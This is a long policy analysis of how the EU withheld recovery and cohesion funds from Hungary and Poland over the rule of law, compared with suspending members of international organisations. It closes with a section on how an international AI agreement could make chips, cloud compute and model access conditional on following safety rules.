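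### A recovery plan that Hungary could finish in time

Hungary submitted the new plan in June. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision amending the Implementing Decision of 15 December 2022* (2026) records the official justification that "objective circumstances" had made the old plan impossible to complete. Hungary cited energy prices, geopolitical shifts, legal changes and delays. It did not mention the previous government's unfinished reforms, probably because the facility's rules allow a state to rewrite its plan only for objective reasons.

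The plan costs €10 billion in total, with €6.51 billion in grants and €3.49 billion in loans. Hungary kept all its grants but gave up about €430 million of the loans it could previously have taken. In November 2023 the Commission backed an advance of €920 million without rule-of-law conditions, as Tidey reported at the time, and Hungary received it around the turn of the year. Hungary had still received no regular payments by 10 July 2026, when Eunews reported, without counting the advance, that the country had not yet received any recovery money.

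Like all member states, Hungary had to complete its milestones by the end of August and request its last payment by the end of September, and the money had to be used by the end of the year. Agence Europe (2026) reported two days after the Hungarian election that the Commission had not yet assessed any of the 27 super milestones, because Orbán's government had never requested a payment.

The deadlines limited what Hungary could fund. A government can transfer capital to a company or a bank in ten weeks, but it cannot plan and build a railway. The new plan therefore includes capital for the development bank MFB, partly for affordable housing, and for a company that will buy trains. Hungary will also pay €500 million towards the EU's AI "gigafactories" (large computing centres) and another €500 million towards IRIS², a European satellite network. Orbán's government had also wanted to send much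 of the money through MFB, but the new plan adds a reform of the bank's management and controls.

Other items in the plan must have been largely complete already. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision* (2026) requires, for example, 579,000 laptops for schools and 110 childcare facilities, which Hungary could hardly have bought and built over one summer. The facility's rules let a state count earlier projects that meet the conditions, so EU money will partly reimburse work Hungary had already paid for.

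On 31 August the investment minister, Dávid Vitézy, announced that Hungary had met every milestone, according to Xinhua's *Hungary meets conditions to unlock 10 bln euros in EU recovery funds* (2026). He said this had taken more than 100 pieces of legislation, many of them against corruption. Legislating this quickly leaves less time for public consultation. The EU had complained that Orbán rushed laws through without real consultation, and the new plan requires the government to give the public enough time to comment on draft laws.

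### Which reforms could block the whole payment

The Council's decision of July 2026 lists 24 milestones that Hungary had to complete before it could receive any money, although news reports that year still referred to 27 "super milestones". Seven of the 24 concern corruption and the transparency of public money, three concern procurement, four concern the courts, and ten concern the management and audit of EU funds.

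Failure on any of these 24 milestones would have blocked the full €10 billion, while failure on any other would only have reduced the payment. Three prominent reforms were in the second group: joining the European Public Prosecutor's Office, setting up a public database of asset declarations and introducing penalties for false declarations. This was surprising because the Commission had criticised the lack of a proper database in 2022 and Orbán's government had never built one. The Commission later accepted all three reforms, but a less willing government could have skipped them and still received most of the money.

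### What the new laws had to contain

The Commission's annex addresses most of the gaps that had weakened Orbán's anti-corruption bodies. The Integrity Authority keeps its powers over a project even if the government withdraws it from EU funding. Other authorities must give it the data it requests within 30 days, and it can take them to court if they fail to act. If it proposes halting a tender, the board that handles procurement disputes must order the halt. The Authority's board members can lose their posts only over a conflict of interest or a final criminal conviction that bears on their work or independence, so an open investigation, like the one into its president in 2025, is not grounds for removal.

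Politicians must declare their property, savings and shares, including stakes in private equity funds, where wealth had been easy to hide. Relatives who live with them must do the same. The Integrity Authority can check the declarations against official databases, and anyone can ask it to do so. But if it finds that the prime minister, a minister or a member of parliament has made a false declaration, it must still refer the matter to another body, which can disagree but must explain its reasons publicly.

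The court review of dropped corruption cases changed more. Prosecutors must now follow the judge's reasoning when they resume a case. If they drop it again, the person who complained can bring the case to trial, and the court may reject the indictment before hearing evidence only on narrow grounds. The Integrity Authority can also use the procedure. The new rules cover offences committed before 2023 if the time limit for prosecution has not passed, so they cover most of Orbán's years in power.

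The reform of the Anti-Corruption Task Force looks weaker. The government must discuss each task force report within two months and justify every proposal it rejects. But the two halves of the task force still have equal votes, and decisions still need a simple majority, so each half can block the other if the chair abstains, as happened in 2025.

The plan goes further on the public interest trusts than the EU originally demanded. In 2022 the Commission asked for procurement and conflict-of-interest rules. The new plan requires those rules for as long as the trusts exist, and also aims to phase the trusts out. Phasing them out is the most direct solution, because a future majority could reopen the boards of existing trusts to politicians with a short amendment, as Orbán's did in 2022. Restoring an abolished trust would be harder and more visible.

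The four court reforms largely repeat those of 2023. The Commission had accepted the 2023 law for the cohesion funds but never assessed the same reforms for a recovery payment.

### Joining the European Public Prosecutor's Office

Magyar reversed Orbán's refusal to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office and began the process before the August deadline (Euronews, 2026). The milestone required only that Hungary notify the Commission that it intended to take part. The notification had to include a request that the office be able to pursue offences committed since 1 June 2021, the day it started work. The office can therefore investigate almost five years of EU spending under Orbán.

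The Commission has since approved Hungary's entry into the European Public Prosecutor's Office. In the announcement, reproduced by CDE Almería, an EU documentation centre at a Spanish university, von der Leyen called the decision an important step against fraud and corruption. Hungary must then propose three candidates for the post of European prosecutor, and the Council appoints one of them after hearing an independent panel. The office began as a project of only some member states, but the decision will make its rules part of ordinary EU law, and every country that joins the EU in future will have to accept them.

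### One unmet condition, and no payment yet

On 20 November the Commission found that Hungary had met 126 of the 127 milestones and targets. Gaál (2026), in *EU Commission Gives Preliminary Green Light to Hungary’s EUR 10 bln Recovery*, writes that Hungary had only partly completed the remaining one, an interim report on how well certain tax rules work. The report is probably part of a reform that stops companies from cutting their tax bills by sending money to low-tax countries, because that reform included an independent evaluation. The report is unrelated to courts or corruption.

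The Commission will reduce the payment if it still considers the report incomplete in its final assessment. Sources quoted in Euronews' *EU Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn recovery fund payment* (2026) expected the penalty to be "minimal".

Two steps remain before Hungary receives the rest. First, the Economic and Financial Committee, a group of senior officials from finance ministries and central banks, has four weeks, until about 18 December, to give its opinion. If the opinion is favourable, the Commission can then adopt a payment decision. Hungary also has two months to respond on the tax report, according to The Brussels Times' *Hungary’s €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark* (2026). That period ends in January 2027, after the facility's final date, so Hungary has good reason to reply sooner. The dispute over the report does not delay payment for the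 other 126 items.

### Did the EU pay for laws or for results?

Daniel Freund, a German Green MEP, objected that the Commission had acted before the reforms were working in practice. The Commission maintained that reforms deliver results, meaning that a government that does what the EU asks gets its money. Releasing the money quickly gives other governments a reason to cooperate, but it does not answer Freund's objection, because it does not show that Hungary's new institutions can stop corruption.

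In her opinion on the 2023 release, Tamara Ćapeta proposed a stricter standard, that reforms must be both in force and applied before the Commission pays. She developed it for the cohesion rules, and the Court has not yet adopted it even for those, but it is still a useful test for the 2026 releases.

The 2026 reforms appear to pass the first half of the test. Most of the corruption milestones required new legislation to enter into force, and the Commission accepted them all. Publication in the official journal was enough for the court review, and the law on asset declarations only had to require that the public database be built. The plan never required the database to be running, so the Commission could not refuse payment on the grounds that it did not yet exist.

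The requirement that the reforms be applied is harder to satisfy. The Council lifted the suspension only six weeks after the August deadline, so hardly any official can have filed a declaration under the new rules and had it checked, and few corruption cases can have gone through the new court review. The European Public Prosecutor's Office had no Hungarian prosecutor. The court reforms come closer to meeting the requirement, because the National Judicial Council had been using its new powers for more than two years. Some of the anti-corruption bodies, including the Integrity Authority, also had years of experience, though with weaker powers. Overall, the anti-corruption package was in force but largely unapplied, and Ćapeta criticised parts of the 2023 judicial reform for the same reason.

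Under her approach, the Commission could still pay early if it explained why EU money was no longer at risk. The obvious explanation is the change of government. Magyar had campaigned against the system that the EU considered a danger to its budget, and he invited European prosecutors to investigate it. This evidence is relevant because the conditionality regulation lets the EU consider how far a government cooperates. But if trust in Magyar made up for the missing results, Hungary got its money partly because of who governed it, as Fidesz claims.

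The Commission had little choice about the recovery money. If it had waited a year to see how the reforms worked, the facility would have closed and Hungary would have lost the full €10 billion because of its previous government's delays. Euronews noted in August that the cohesion money had no immediate deadline, but the 2024 instalment, worth roughly €1 billion, would have lapsed at the end of December. The Council could have waited until then for more evidence, or lifted the measures in stages.

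The risk that a government will reverse the reforms is greater after a single payment. Hungary's first request for recovery money was also its last, so the Commission will have no later instalment to withhold. To compensate, the new plan includes rules on control and audit that continue after 2026 and a monitoring committee in which independent civil society groups hold at least half the seats. The EU could use the conditionality regulation again if a future government dismantles the reforms, but that would protect only money it has not yet paid.

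### What stayed blocked

About €2.2 billion of the cohesion money in the May agreement remained frozen after the October release, and the November assessment did not release it. This money was probably tied mainly to academic freedom, one of the concerns under the Charter condition, because phasing out the trusts addresses that concern.

The agreement left two other Charter concerns, the child protection law and asylum, for later. In June the government put forward a bill to meet the EU's conditions on corruption and institutions. DTEurope, a small news site, reported that the bill dealt with neither migration nor "ideological or worldview issues". The omission was probably deliberate, because Magyar had won over many former Fidesz voters, and a fight over migration or gay rights would have given Fidesz its strongest issues as the August deadline approached.

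The sums at stake were also much smaller. About €17 billion was frozen at the start of 2026, and the May agreement covered €16.4 billion of it. Part of the difference is the €430 million in loans that Hungary gave up, so the amount tied to the child protection law and asylum was probably a few hundred million euros at most. This estimate is rough because the totals are rounded, but it suggests that the EU had little financial pressure left to apply on the two issues Magyar least wanted to address.

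The Court's daily penalty, which adds up to €365 million a year, continues until Hungary complies with the asylum ruling, whatever the Commission decides about the blocked funds. The new government must also decide whether the rule on applying for asylum through embassies will continue after 2026.

### The judgment on the child protection law

Hungary's parliament passed the child protection law in June 2021, as part of a bill that also toughened penalties for sexual offences against children. The law limits material about homosexuality and gender transition in schools, advertising and bookshops and on television. The Commission took Hungary to the Court of Justice over the law in December 2022 (case C-769/22). The European Parliament and more than a dozen member states joined the case on the Commission's side.

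The Commission argued that the law obstructed the EU's single market, for example by restricting broadcasters and online services, and that it violated Charter rights, including human dignity, private life, free expression and the ban on discrimination. It also asked the judges to find a separate breach of Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, which lists the Union's values. No earlier case against a member state had made such a claim. Unlike the Article 7 procedure, a court case does not require a vote among governments.

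Hungary argued that the law protected children's development and parents' right to raise their children according to their own beliefs. Ćapeta, who advised the Court in this case too, accepted that a state may shield minors from pornography, but EU law already allowed that. She found that Hungary had produced no evidence that ordinary portrayals of gay and transgender people harm children. In her view, the law rested on a judgment that gay and transgender people's lives are worth less than others'.

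The Court ruled against Hungary in April 2026, the month of the election, so the duty to comply fell to Magyar's government. Such a ruling obliges a state to change its law, but it does not repeal the law and imposes no fine. If Hungary does nothing, the Commission can return to the Court and ask for financial penalties, as it did over asylum.

The judgment also makes it harder for the Commission to release the blocked money through a political compromise. Before April, the Commission had only its own view that the law violated the Charter, which it could have revised. Now it can hardly find that Hungary meets the Charter condition on this point while the law remains unchanged.

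## Does withholding benefits work better than suspending a member?

In the EU, withholding benefits has worked better than formally suspending a member, mainly because the EU managed to use it. It also kept EU money out of a system the Commission did not trust. But neither tool has a good record of making a government give up the practices that keep it in power, and a government that loses only money can still veto common decisions.

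A sanction can succeed in three ways. The organisation may actually use it, the member may change its conduct, or the sanction may protect the organisation's money and rules.

| Test | Formal suspension | Benefit withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Never in the EU, but about 100 times in other organisations since 1939 | Against Hungary and Poland |
| Change in conduct | No measurable gain in democracy on average | New laws, but limited change in practice until the government lost office |
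| Protection | Removes the member's vote and veto | Protects money not yet paid, but leaves the veto |

### What makes a government comply?

The political scientists Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier developed the "external incentives model" to explain why Central and Eastern European countries adopted EU rules before joining. It assumes that governments compare what they gain by complying with what they lose. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2004), in *Governance by Conditionality*, found that it explained the adoption of EU rules best. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017), in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, list the factors that decide whether a condition works:

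- the size of the reward and how soon it arrives
- how clearly the EU states what the government must do
- whether the government believes that the EU will pay if it complies and refuse if it does not
- the cost of complying at home, including the risk of losing power.

The core of the argument fits into a simple inequality. A government complies if

V × (p − q) > C

where V is the value of the money to the government, p is the chance of receiving it after complying, q is the chance of receiving it anyway, and C is the cost of complying.

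Suppose the money is worth 10 to a government, and its chance of receiving it is 90% if it complies (p) and 20% if it doesn't (q). The government then gains 7 by complying, so it will accept any reform that costs it less than 7. If it believes that a well-timed veto would also free the money, q might rise to 60%, which would reduce the gain from complying to 3. Doubts about whether the EU will ever pay also reduce the gain, because they lower p.

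The release of €10.2 billion in December 2023 could therefore do damage even if the Commission never agreed to a trade, because Orbán only had to believe that pressure had worked. His later plan to recover the remaining money in the next budget negotiations suggests that his government put q well above zero.

What a government loses by complying varies even more than the reward. A new rule on food labels does a government little harm, but ministers may lose their jobs or their freedom if they allow an independent prosecutor. Money for the country cannot easily make up for that, because most of the benefit goes to the public and not to the ministers.

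In the 1990s, Vladimír Mečiar in Slovakia and Franjo Tuđman in Croatia kept their undemocratic practices even though these stood in the way of EU membership, a far larger reward than any grant. Sedelmeier (2016) cites both cases in *Political safeguards against democratic backsliding in the EU* and concludes that material sanctions work least well on the governments that depend most on such practices. Hungary's unfinished anti-corruption reforms fit this conclusion.

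He saw more hope in narrow demands. A government might give up one source of power, such as control of the media, to avoid losing a particular sum if it could keep its other powers. Hungary's judicial reform of 2023 looks like such a bargain. But a government can use the powers it keeps to undermine the concession it made.

Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier also used the model to predict, wrongly, that countries would comply less once they had joined, because the EU could no longer withhold membership. From 2008 to 2015, the Commission sent most newer members fewer formal warnings over breaches of EU law than it sent most older ones. Poland was the main exception. The model's predictions are more accurate on democracy, where governments have more to lose by complying and the threat of Article 7 was never credible. The published version, *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, singles out credibility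 in its abstract as a crucial condition for success.

### Persuasion or punishment?

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states generally intend to keep the agreements they sign. When states fall short, it is usually because the rules are vague, they lack money or expertise, or change takes time, rather than because they gain from it. Chayes and Chayes therefore recommended that organisations clarify their rules, monitor members openly, and help and persuade them. They considered sanctions costly and hard to organise.

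George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states often comply because an agreement asks little of them. They measured the depth of an agreement by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. They argued that deeper agreements give states more reason to cheat and so need stronger penalties.

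Hungary fits this second view better. The EU's conditions named specific laws and deadlines, so vagueness was not the main problem. Lack of capacity was not the main problem either, since Hungary's parliament passed the main anti-corruption laws within months in 2022. The Council also tried something close to Chayes and Chayes's approach in its Article 7 hearings, but Hungary's conduct did not improve.

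Social pressure has worked inside the EU at least once. In 2012 Romania's prime minister, Victor Ponta, tried to weaken the Constitutional Court during a campaign to remove the president. Ponta gave way, which Sedelmeier attributes mainly to social pressure from the EU rather than material sanctions. He thinks such pressure needs favourable conditions and works best when the procedure is formal, public and impartial. The EU's dealings with Hungary met these criteria only in part, because ministers held the Article 7 hearings behind closed doors and Fidesz belonged to the European People's Party for the first years of the dispute.

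### How often do organisations suspend members?

The EU has failed to suspend Hungary, but other intergovernmental organisations have suspended members. *The Punishment Phase* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2014) reports 95 suspensions since the Second World War. Of these, 53 followed "political backsliding", a broad category that includes coups, rigged elections and human-rights violations. Of the 229 founding charters the paper examines, 77 provided for suspension, but only 18 combined such a clause with a commitment to democracy, human rights or the rule of law.

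Some organisations suspend members quickly. The African Union suspended Egypt within days of the military coup in July 2013, and suspended ten countries in total between 2008 and 2013. It is clear when a coup happened and who carried it out, but Orbán's majority changed Hungary law by law over many years, so other EU governments never faced a single moment at which they had to respond.

In a statistical analysis of cases from 1980 to 2007, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that international organisations were more likely to suspend weaker states, repeat offenders and those that had committed serious violations. *Replication Data for: Credible Commitments?*, which covers 1980 to 2010, reports in its summary that members protect states with large oil reserves. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also found that voting rules and a large membership can give members more chances to block a suspension.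 The EU's inaction fits this pattern, since it has 27 members and requires near-unanimity to find a serious breach.

A regional organisation can suspend a member without a written procedure. Hellquist and Palestini (2020), in *Regional sanctions and the struggle for democracy*, note that the Caribbean Community and the Central American Integration System both suspended members without having a formal sanctions policy. They describe the EU, which has had a suspension clause since the 1990s, as late and very hesitant. Suspension depends more on whether enough governments want to act and whether a reluctant minority can stop them.

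Withholding benefits solved the second problem, because no single ally of Hungary could block it. The will to act also grew over time. Blauberger and Sedelmeier point to the disruption of common policies and rising concern among voters in other member states. A 2025 study by Max Heermann, Sharon Baute and Dirk Leuffen found that a large majority of EU citizens want the EU to protect democracy, according to AlphaGalileo's *Public support for rule enforcement to stop the decline of democracy*.

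### Do suspended states change?

The best evidence on the effects of suspension comes from *The Reputational Consequences of IO Membership Suspension for Democratic Backsliding*, a conference draft by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024). They count 104 suspensions between 1939 and 2022, more than half of them for backsliding, and compare countries in years with and without a suspension. A coup frightens investors whether or not anyone suspends the country, so they control for coups, flawed elections, falling human-rights scores and wars. They also use models that first estimate which states are likely to commit a violation.

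One study found that suspension hurts a country's reputation. From 1984 to 2017, it was associated with a drop of 2.7 points on a 100-point scale that rates political risk for investors. Only poorer states suffered this loss. Suspended states were also more likely to face later sanctions from the United Nations and others.

But suspension did not improve democracy scores, bring elections sooner or ease civil wars. Human rights were worse while a suspension lasted, though according to the paper this probably reflects the crisis that led to the suspension. The paper lacked the data to test for smaller concessions, such as a promise to revise the constitution. Its results are averages, and the comparison for domestic reforms is weaker than the one for reputation because it does not account for all the lasting differences between countries.

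Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas later published a book based on nearly 500 cases in which states withdrew from organisations or were suspended. In their article about the book, *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), they add that other countries become less likely to sign treaties with states that leave or face suspension, and that these states win fewer temporary seats on the UN Security Council. A government fighting for its survival may still consider these consequences acceptable.

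About 80% of suspended states eventually return, according to United Nations University's *Episode 10*, a podcast with von Borzyskowski. A state's return does not necessarily mean that the suspension succeeded, because the organisation may simply have decided that it needed the member back. The Arab League suspended Syria in 2011 over its violence against protesters and readmitted it in 2023, while Bashar al-Assad was still in power.

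These data cover only suspension, so they cannot show which tool works better. Most of the cases also differ from Hungary's in important ways, because Hungary is richer than the typical suspended state and its government won elections instead of seizing power. Organisations also sometimes use both tools at once. After the 2009 coup in Honduras, the Organization of American States suspended the country and the Central American Integration System had its regional bank freeze loans, so it is hard to tell how much each measure contributed.

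### Poland: €137 billion for a plan

Poland is the closest comparison to Hungary. The Law and Justice party (PiS), in power from 2015, gave politicians more control over judicial appointments and created a Disciplinary Chamber that could punish judges. In June 2022 the Commission endorsed Poland's recovery plan but made payment conditional on court reforms. It also withheld cohesion money over compliance with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. *‘Unfreezing’ EU Funds at a Whim?* (2026), a legal analysis, puts the blocked amounts at €59.8 billion in recovery money and €76.5 billion in cohesion money.

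Under this pressure, PiS closed the Disciplinary Chamber, but the Commission judged its reforms insufficient. As in Hungary, the government made a visible concession and kept most of its influence over the courts.

PiS lost its majority in October 2023, and Donald Tusk became prime minister that December. In February 2024 his justice minister, Adam Bodnar, presented an action plan for restoring the rule of law. On 29 February the Commission unlocked up to €137 billion for Poland, although parliament had not yet enacted the plan's main reforms and President Andrzej Duda, an ally of PiS, could veto them. Poland still had to carry out projects and meet further milestones to collect all of the money.

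The Commission ended the Article 7 case against Poland that May, citing the action plan and the new government's commitment to respect EU court rulings. In June 2025 Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS supported, won the presidential election with 50.9% of the vote, so Tusk's government still faced a president who could block its court reforms. The legal analysis describes the release as a gamble that the Commission lost.

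That judgement is fair on the law but somewhat harsh on the policy. The recovery facility allows payment only for milestones that a country has met, not for promises to meet them. But waiting would have punished a cooperative government for a veto held by its opponents, and left Poland less time to spend the recovery money before the 2026 deadline. The Commission could have released the money in stages to keep some pressure on both sides.

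The release of €137 billion to Poland is harder to defend legally than the release of €10.2 billion to Hungary in December 2023. Hungary had at least passed its judicial reform. Under Tamara Ćapeta's test, which requires reforms to be in force and applied, the Commission would have had to explain in detail why it paid Poland so early. Yet the European Parliament sued only over the Hungarian release.

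In 2026 the Commission was stricter with Magyar than it had been with Tusk, requiring Hungary to pass its anti-corruption laws before it released funds. Hungary could pass them because Magyar had a two-thirds majority, so the difference in treatment reflects the two countries' constitutions as much as the Commission's standards.

### What can two changes of government prove?

The governments of Poland and Hungary both lost power while the EU was withholding money from their countries. Kim Lane Scheppele argues that the frozen funds contributed to Poland's democratic opening in 2023 and helped fuel the challenge to Orbán, according to Stanford's *Guarding Democracy from Within*. The claim is plausible, but two cases are too few to prove it, and Orbán won easily in April 2022, when Hungary still had no approved recovery plan and therefore no recovery money.

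The cases offer more evidence about what happens after an election. Tusk and Magyar risked little by meeting the EU's conditions, because independent courts and prosecutors mainly threatened their opponents. The reward was large, and both had good reason to expect payment. Under the external incentives model, such governments should cooperate, and they did. Slovakia after Mečiar and Croatia after Tuđman followed a similar course. Sedelmeier writes that the EU did not decide the elections that ended illiberal rule in such countries, but may have helped secure democratic reforms afterwards.

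Withholding benefits may therefore work mainly by giving the next government a reason to reform. Even this is uncertain, because Tusk and Magyar had promised many of the reforms anyway. A stronger test would be a government that weakened the courts, lost EU money and then restored judicial independence while still in office, but neither Hungary nor Poland has had one.

### Which tool protects the organisation better?

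Withholding benefits protects EU money directly. If the Commission does not reimburse a rigged contract, the EU budget does not pay for it, whatever the government does next. This protection is incomplete, since the EU kept paying farm subsidies and advances to Hungary.

Formally suspending Hungary's voting rights would have protected EU decisions, because Hungary would have lost the vetoes it used against aid to Ukraine and sanctions on Russia. In theory, the EU could have both suspended those rights and withheld funds. Article 7 allows it to suspend several kinds of rights once its leaders have found a serious breach, and Sedelmeier notes that these could include EU funding.

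Neither withholding grants nor suspending Hungary's voting rights repairs the damage to mutual trust between member states. Courts in other EU countries must normally recognise Hungarian judgments, for example, and neither measure protects a Hungarian judge from political pressure.

Suspension, or the threat of it, can also lead a member to leave. Greece's military government left the Council of Europe in 1969, before the other members could vote to suspend it, and Greece returned only after the dictatorship fell in 1974. More recently, Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left the West African bloc ECOWAS after it suspended them over coups. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) see such exits as an effort to save face.

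ECOWAS had also imposed severe economic sanctions on Mali and Niger, so they had grievances besides the loss of their seats. Still, a state that keeps its seat and hopes to recover its money has a reason to stay. Neither Hungary nor Poland tried to leave the EU. Losing the vote could have made membership much less attractive, especially for a government that was already telling voters that Brussels was taking away their country's sovereignty.

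### Double standards, collective punishment and selling principles

Critics of the freezes object that the EU treats similar cases differently. The European Court of Auditors found no documented criteria for choosing which countries to pursue, and the treatment of Poland in 2024 strengthens the complaint. Party politics also affects which governments are punished. Sedelmeier (2016), in *Protecting Democracy inside the European Union?*, found that a party group's support for sanctions depends on its commitment to liberal democracy, its attitude to European integration and its ideological distance from the government concerned. Left-wing governments may therefore be easier targets, because centre-right parties are willing to punish a rival and centre-left parties are more willing than centre-right ones to punish an ally.

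This objection also concerns the EU's own conduct. Grabowska-Moroz and Grogan (2025), in *Rule of Law beyond the EU Member States*, note that the Commission's annual rule-of-law reports do not examine the EU institutions themselves. They also describe how four associations of European judges challenged Poland's recovery plan, arguing that its conditions fell short of the Court of Justice's rulings. The General Court dismissed the case in June 2024 because the associations had no right to sue, so it did not examine their argument. The associations appealed, and the president of the Court of Justice then refused to let three rule-of-law organisations join the case.

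These serious faults are a reason to publish the criteria, record why the Commission spares a country and let more people challenge its decisions, but they do not show that Hungary was innocent. Formal suspension would not solve the problem, since governments also protect their allies under Article 7, and organisations elsewhere protect oil-producing states.

The charge of collective punishment applies more strongly to withholding benefits than to suspending a member. Students at Hungary's public interest trusts lost exchanges because of rules they had not made. In their review of research on economic sanctions, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that sanctions achieve their aims in only about a quarter of cases and often go with more poverty and repression. But those studies mostly concern trade and financial restrictions, whereas the EU withheld grants and Hungarians could still trade,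 travel and work across the Union.

Paying a corrupt government also harms people, including honest firms that lose contracts and taxpayers who pay too much. Taking away a country's vote would affect its whole population too, because they would have to obey laws their government could not vote on. The practical question is whether the EU can limit the harm. The duty to pay recipients limited it for people with signed grants but not for those who had yet to receive one.

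A third objection is that if the EU pays for principles such as judicial independence, a rich enough government may decide to do without the money. Hungary's asylum policy illustrates this danger, because the government accepted a penalty of €1 million a day and continued to break the law. A government with a veto may also demand the money without the reform, as the bargaining of December 2022 showed.

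Formal suspension is also open to such trading. In late 2026, MEPs were bargaining over closing Hungary's Article 7 case along with parliamentary posts. Judges can do more to limit trades over money, because they can examine whether a country met its conditions, while under Article 7 they can review only the procedure. But the Commission could still set weak conditions at the start.

### Conditions in the budget for 2028 to 2034

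In July 2025 the Commission proposed a budget of almost €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034, with broader conditions than the current one. Each country would receive most of its EU money through a single national plan that combines cohesion funds, farm subsidies and several smaller programmes. As with the recovery facility, the Commission would pay when a country reaches agreed milestones and targets. Respect for the Charter and the rule of law would become a condition of these plans, and the conditionality regulation would continue to protect the whole budget.

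Under the external incentives model, the proposal raises the value of the reward and could make the conditions clearer, but it does not make reform easier for a government that relies on compliant prosecutors. A larger threat may also be less believable, because the Commission would hesitate to block a plan if farmers across the country could lose their subsidies. Whether the threat is believable therefore depends largely on whether the Commission can stop payments for one part of the plan and continue the rest.

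The Commission also wants the power to redirect money that a country loses over such breaches to programmes the EU runs itself, including those that support civil society and fight corruption. This would partly answer the charge of collective punishment if organisations in the affected country could apply. It would also remove an incentive for other governments to leave the money unspent, which currently reduces what they must pay into the budget.

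The plan is still a proposal. The Council must approve the overall budget unanimously, and the Parliament must consent. The detailed rules for the national plans need only a qualified majority in the Council and the Parliament's approval. EU leaders aim to reach a political deal by the end of 2026, which would leave a year to finish the laws before the current budget ends.

Until then, a government that expects to lose money under the new conditions can hold up the entire budget to weaken them, as Hungary and Poland did in 2020.

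## What compute or model access could an AI agreement withhold?

The EU could withhold money from Hungary because it has a common budget and pays it out over several years. States in an AI agreement would probably have no such budget, but they could withhold compute (the specialised chips and data centres developers use to train and run AI models) or model access (permission to use a model through its owner's servers or to hold a copy of it). Researchers have proposed making both conditional on following safety rules. In practice, the United States restricts chips mainly to keep them from China, companies restrict access to their own models, and the international declarations of late 2026 don't provide for withholding anything.

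### Which benefits can a supplier take back?

| Benefit | Who controls it | How to cut it off | How quickly | Can the supplier take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | The US and a few other governments in the supply chain | Refuse an export licence | Shipments stop at once, but the shortage builds over years | No, unless the chips have built-in controls |
| Rented cloud computing | The data centre's operator and the governments that regulate it or its chips | Close the account | Within hours, unless the law sets a longer deadline | Yes, but customers keep the models they have trained |
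| Use of a model through its owner's servers | The company that owns the model, and its government | Block the user | At once | Yes, but users keep the answers they have received |
| Copies of model weights | Anyone who holds a copy | Withhold the next version | At once for new versions | No |

Governments control new chips through export licences, which are permits to send a particular product to a particular buyer. They often announce in advance whether they will normally refuse applications (a "presumption of denial") or consider each sale on its merits (case-by-case review). The US can require licences even for chips made in Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips come from, because the factories use American technology.

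Refusing an export licence does not affect the chips a country already has. In May 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security clarified its licensing rules and told genuine data-centre operators that they did not have to stop using or servicing their existing chips until further notice (BIS 2026). An export ban therefore works like the EU's block on future payments to Hungary, which let the country keep the money it had already received. Existing chips lose value as faster ones appear, and a supplier could speed this up by refusing repairs and software updates.

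Engineers have proposed mechanisms inside chips that would give suppliers control over them after delivery. One is a location check, in which a chip replies to a signal from a server at a known place. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance of the server. Another is a usage control, under which a chip slows down or stops unless it receives a new digital licence every few weeks. A supplier could then withdraw computing power in stages, much as the EU pays grants in instalments.

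These controls are not yet reliable enough for an agreement to depend on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) warns that owners could probably get around remote checks, for example by refusing to update a chip's built-in software. It proposes starting with inspectors who have physical access to the chips. Buyers may also reject chips that a foreign government can switch off, and a hacker who found the mechanism could disable a whole country's data centres.

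Cloud computing is easier to withdraw because the customer never has the chips. The operator can end the service remotely, and a customer halfway through training a model could lose weeks of work. But a customer who has finished training and downloaded the model can keep running it elsewhere. A government can also restrict cloud services abroad by attaching conditions to the chips they use.

A company that offers a model through its own servers has the most direct control over access. Users send requests over the internet and receive answers, but never hold the model's weights, the numbers that define it. The company can immediately block an account, an organisation or a whole country. Some users will get around a block through resellers or false identities, and they may already have used the model's answers to train a cheaper model of their own.

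Once someone else has a copy of the weights, the owner cannot recall it. The problem is greatest with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using models already released. They would instead try to stop large modifications, because that much further training needs many chips. Running a model also takes chips, but far fewer than training one.

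### Proposals for conditional access

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country would have to adopt minimum safety rules and show that it could enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips, models and other inputs to those countries. The scheme would not cover AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

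The idea comes from aviation, shipping and finance. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, judges countries on 11 practical outcomes as well as on their laws, and publishes lists of those with weak controls. Trager and colleagues expect AI certification to include a similar check on results. That would address a problem the EU had with Hungary, whose 2022 anti-corruption laws changed little in practice.

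Trager and colleagues also suggest what the standards might require. Countries would license data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, AI models trained with more than, say, 10²⁴ operations, and the firms that train those models. Data centres would not be allowed to rent computing power to unlicensed developers, and could lose their own licence if they did. Smaller countries could ask the organisation to monitor firms for them, so the cost of building a regulator would not keep them out.

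The most distinctive part of the proposal is a way to make members enforce it. A country might have to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. A country that lost its certificate would automatically lose access to chips and markets unless other governments acted together to spare it. The European Commission's original 2018 proposal for the conditionality regulation had a similar default.

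Trager and colleagues acknowledge that automatic enforcement would be harder to agree on, and that the system could collapse if a major market left. In their proposal, a country would need certification to receive chips, but certification would not guarantee that it received them. A country could therefore adopt every rule and still be refused chips because of a political dispute with the supplier, which would weaken its reason to comply.

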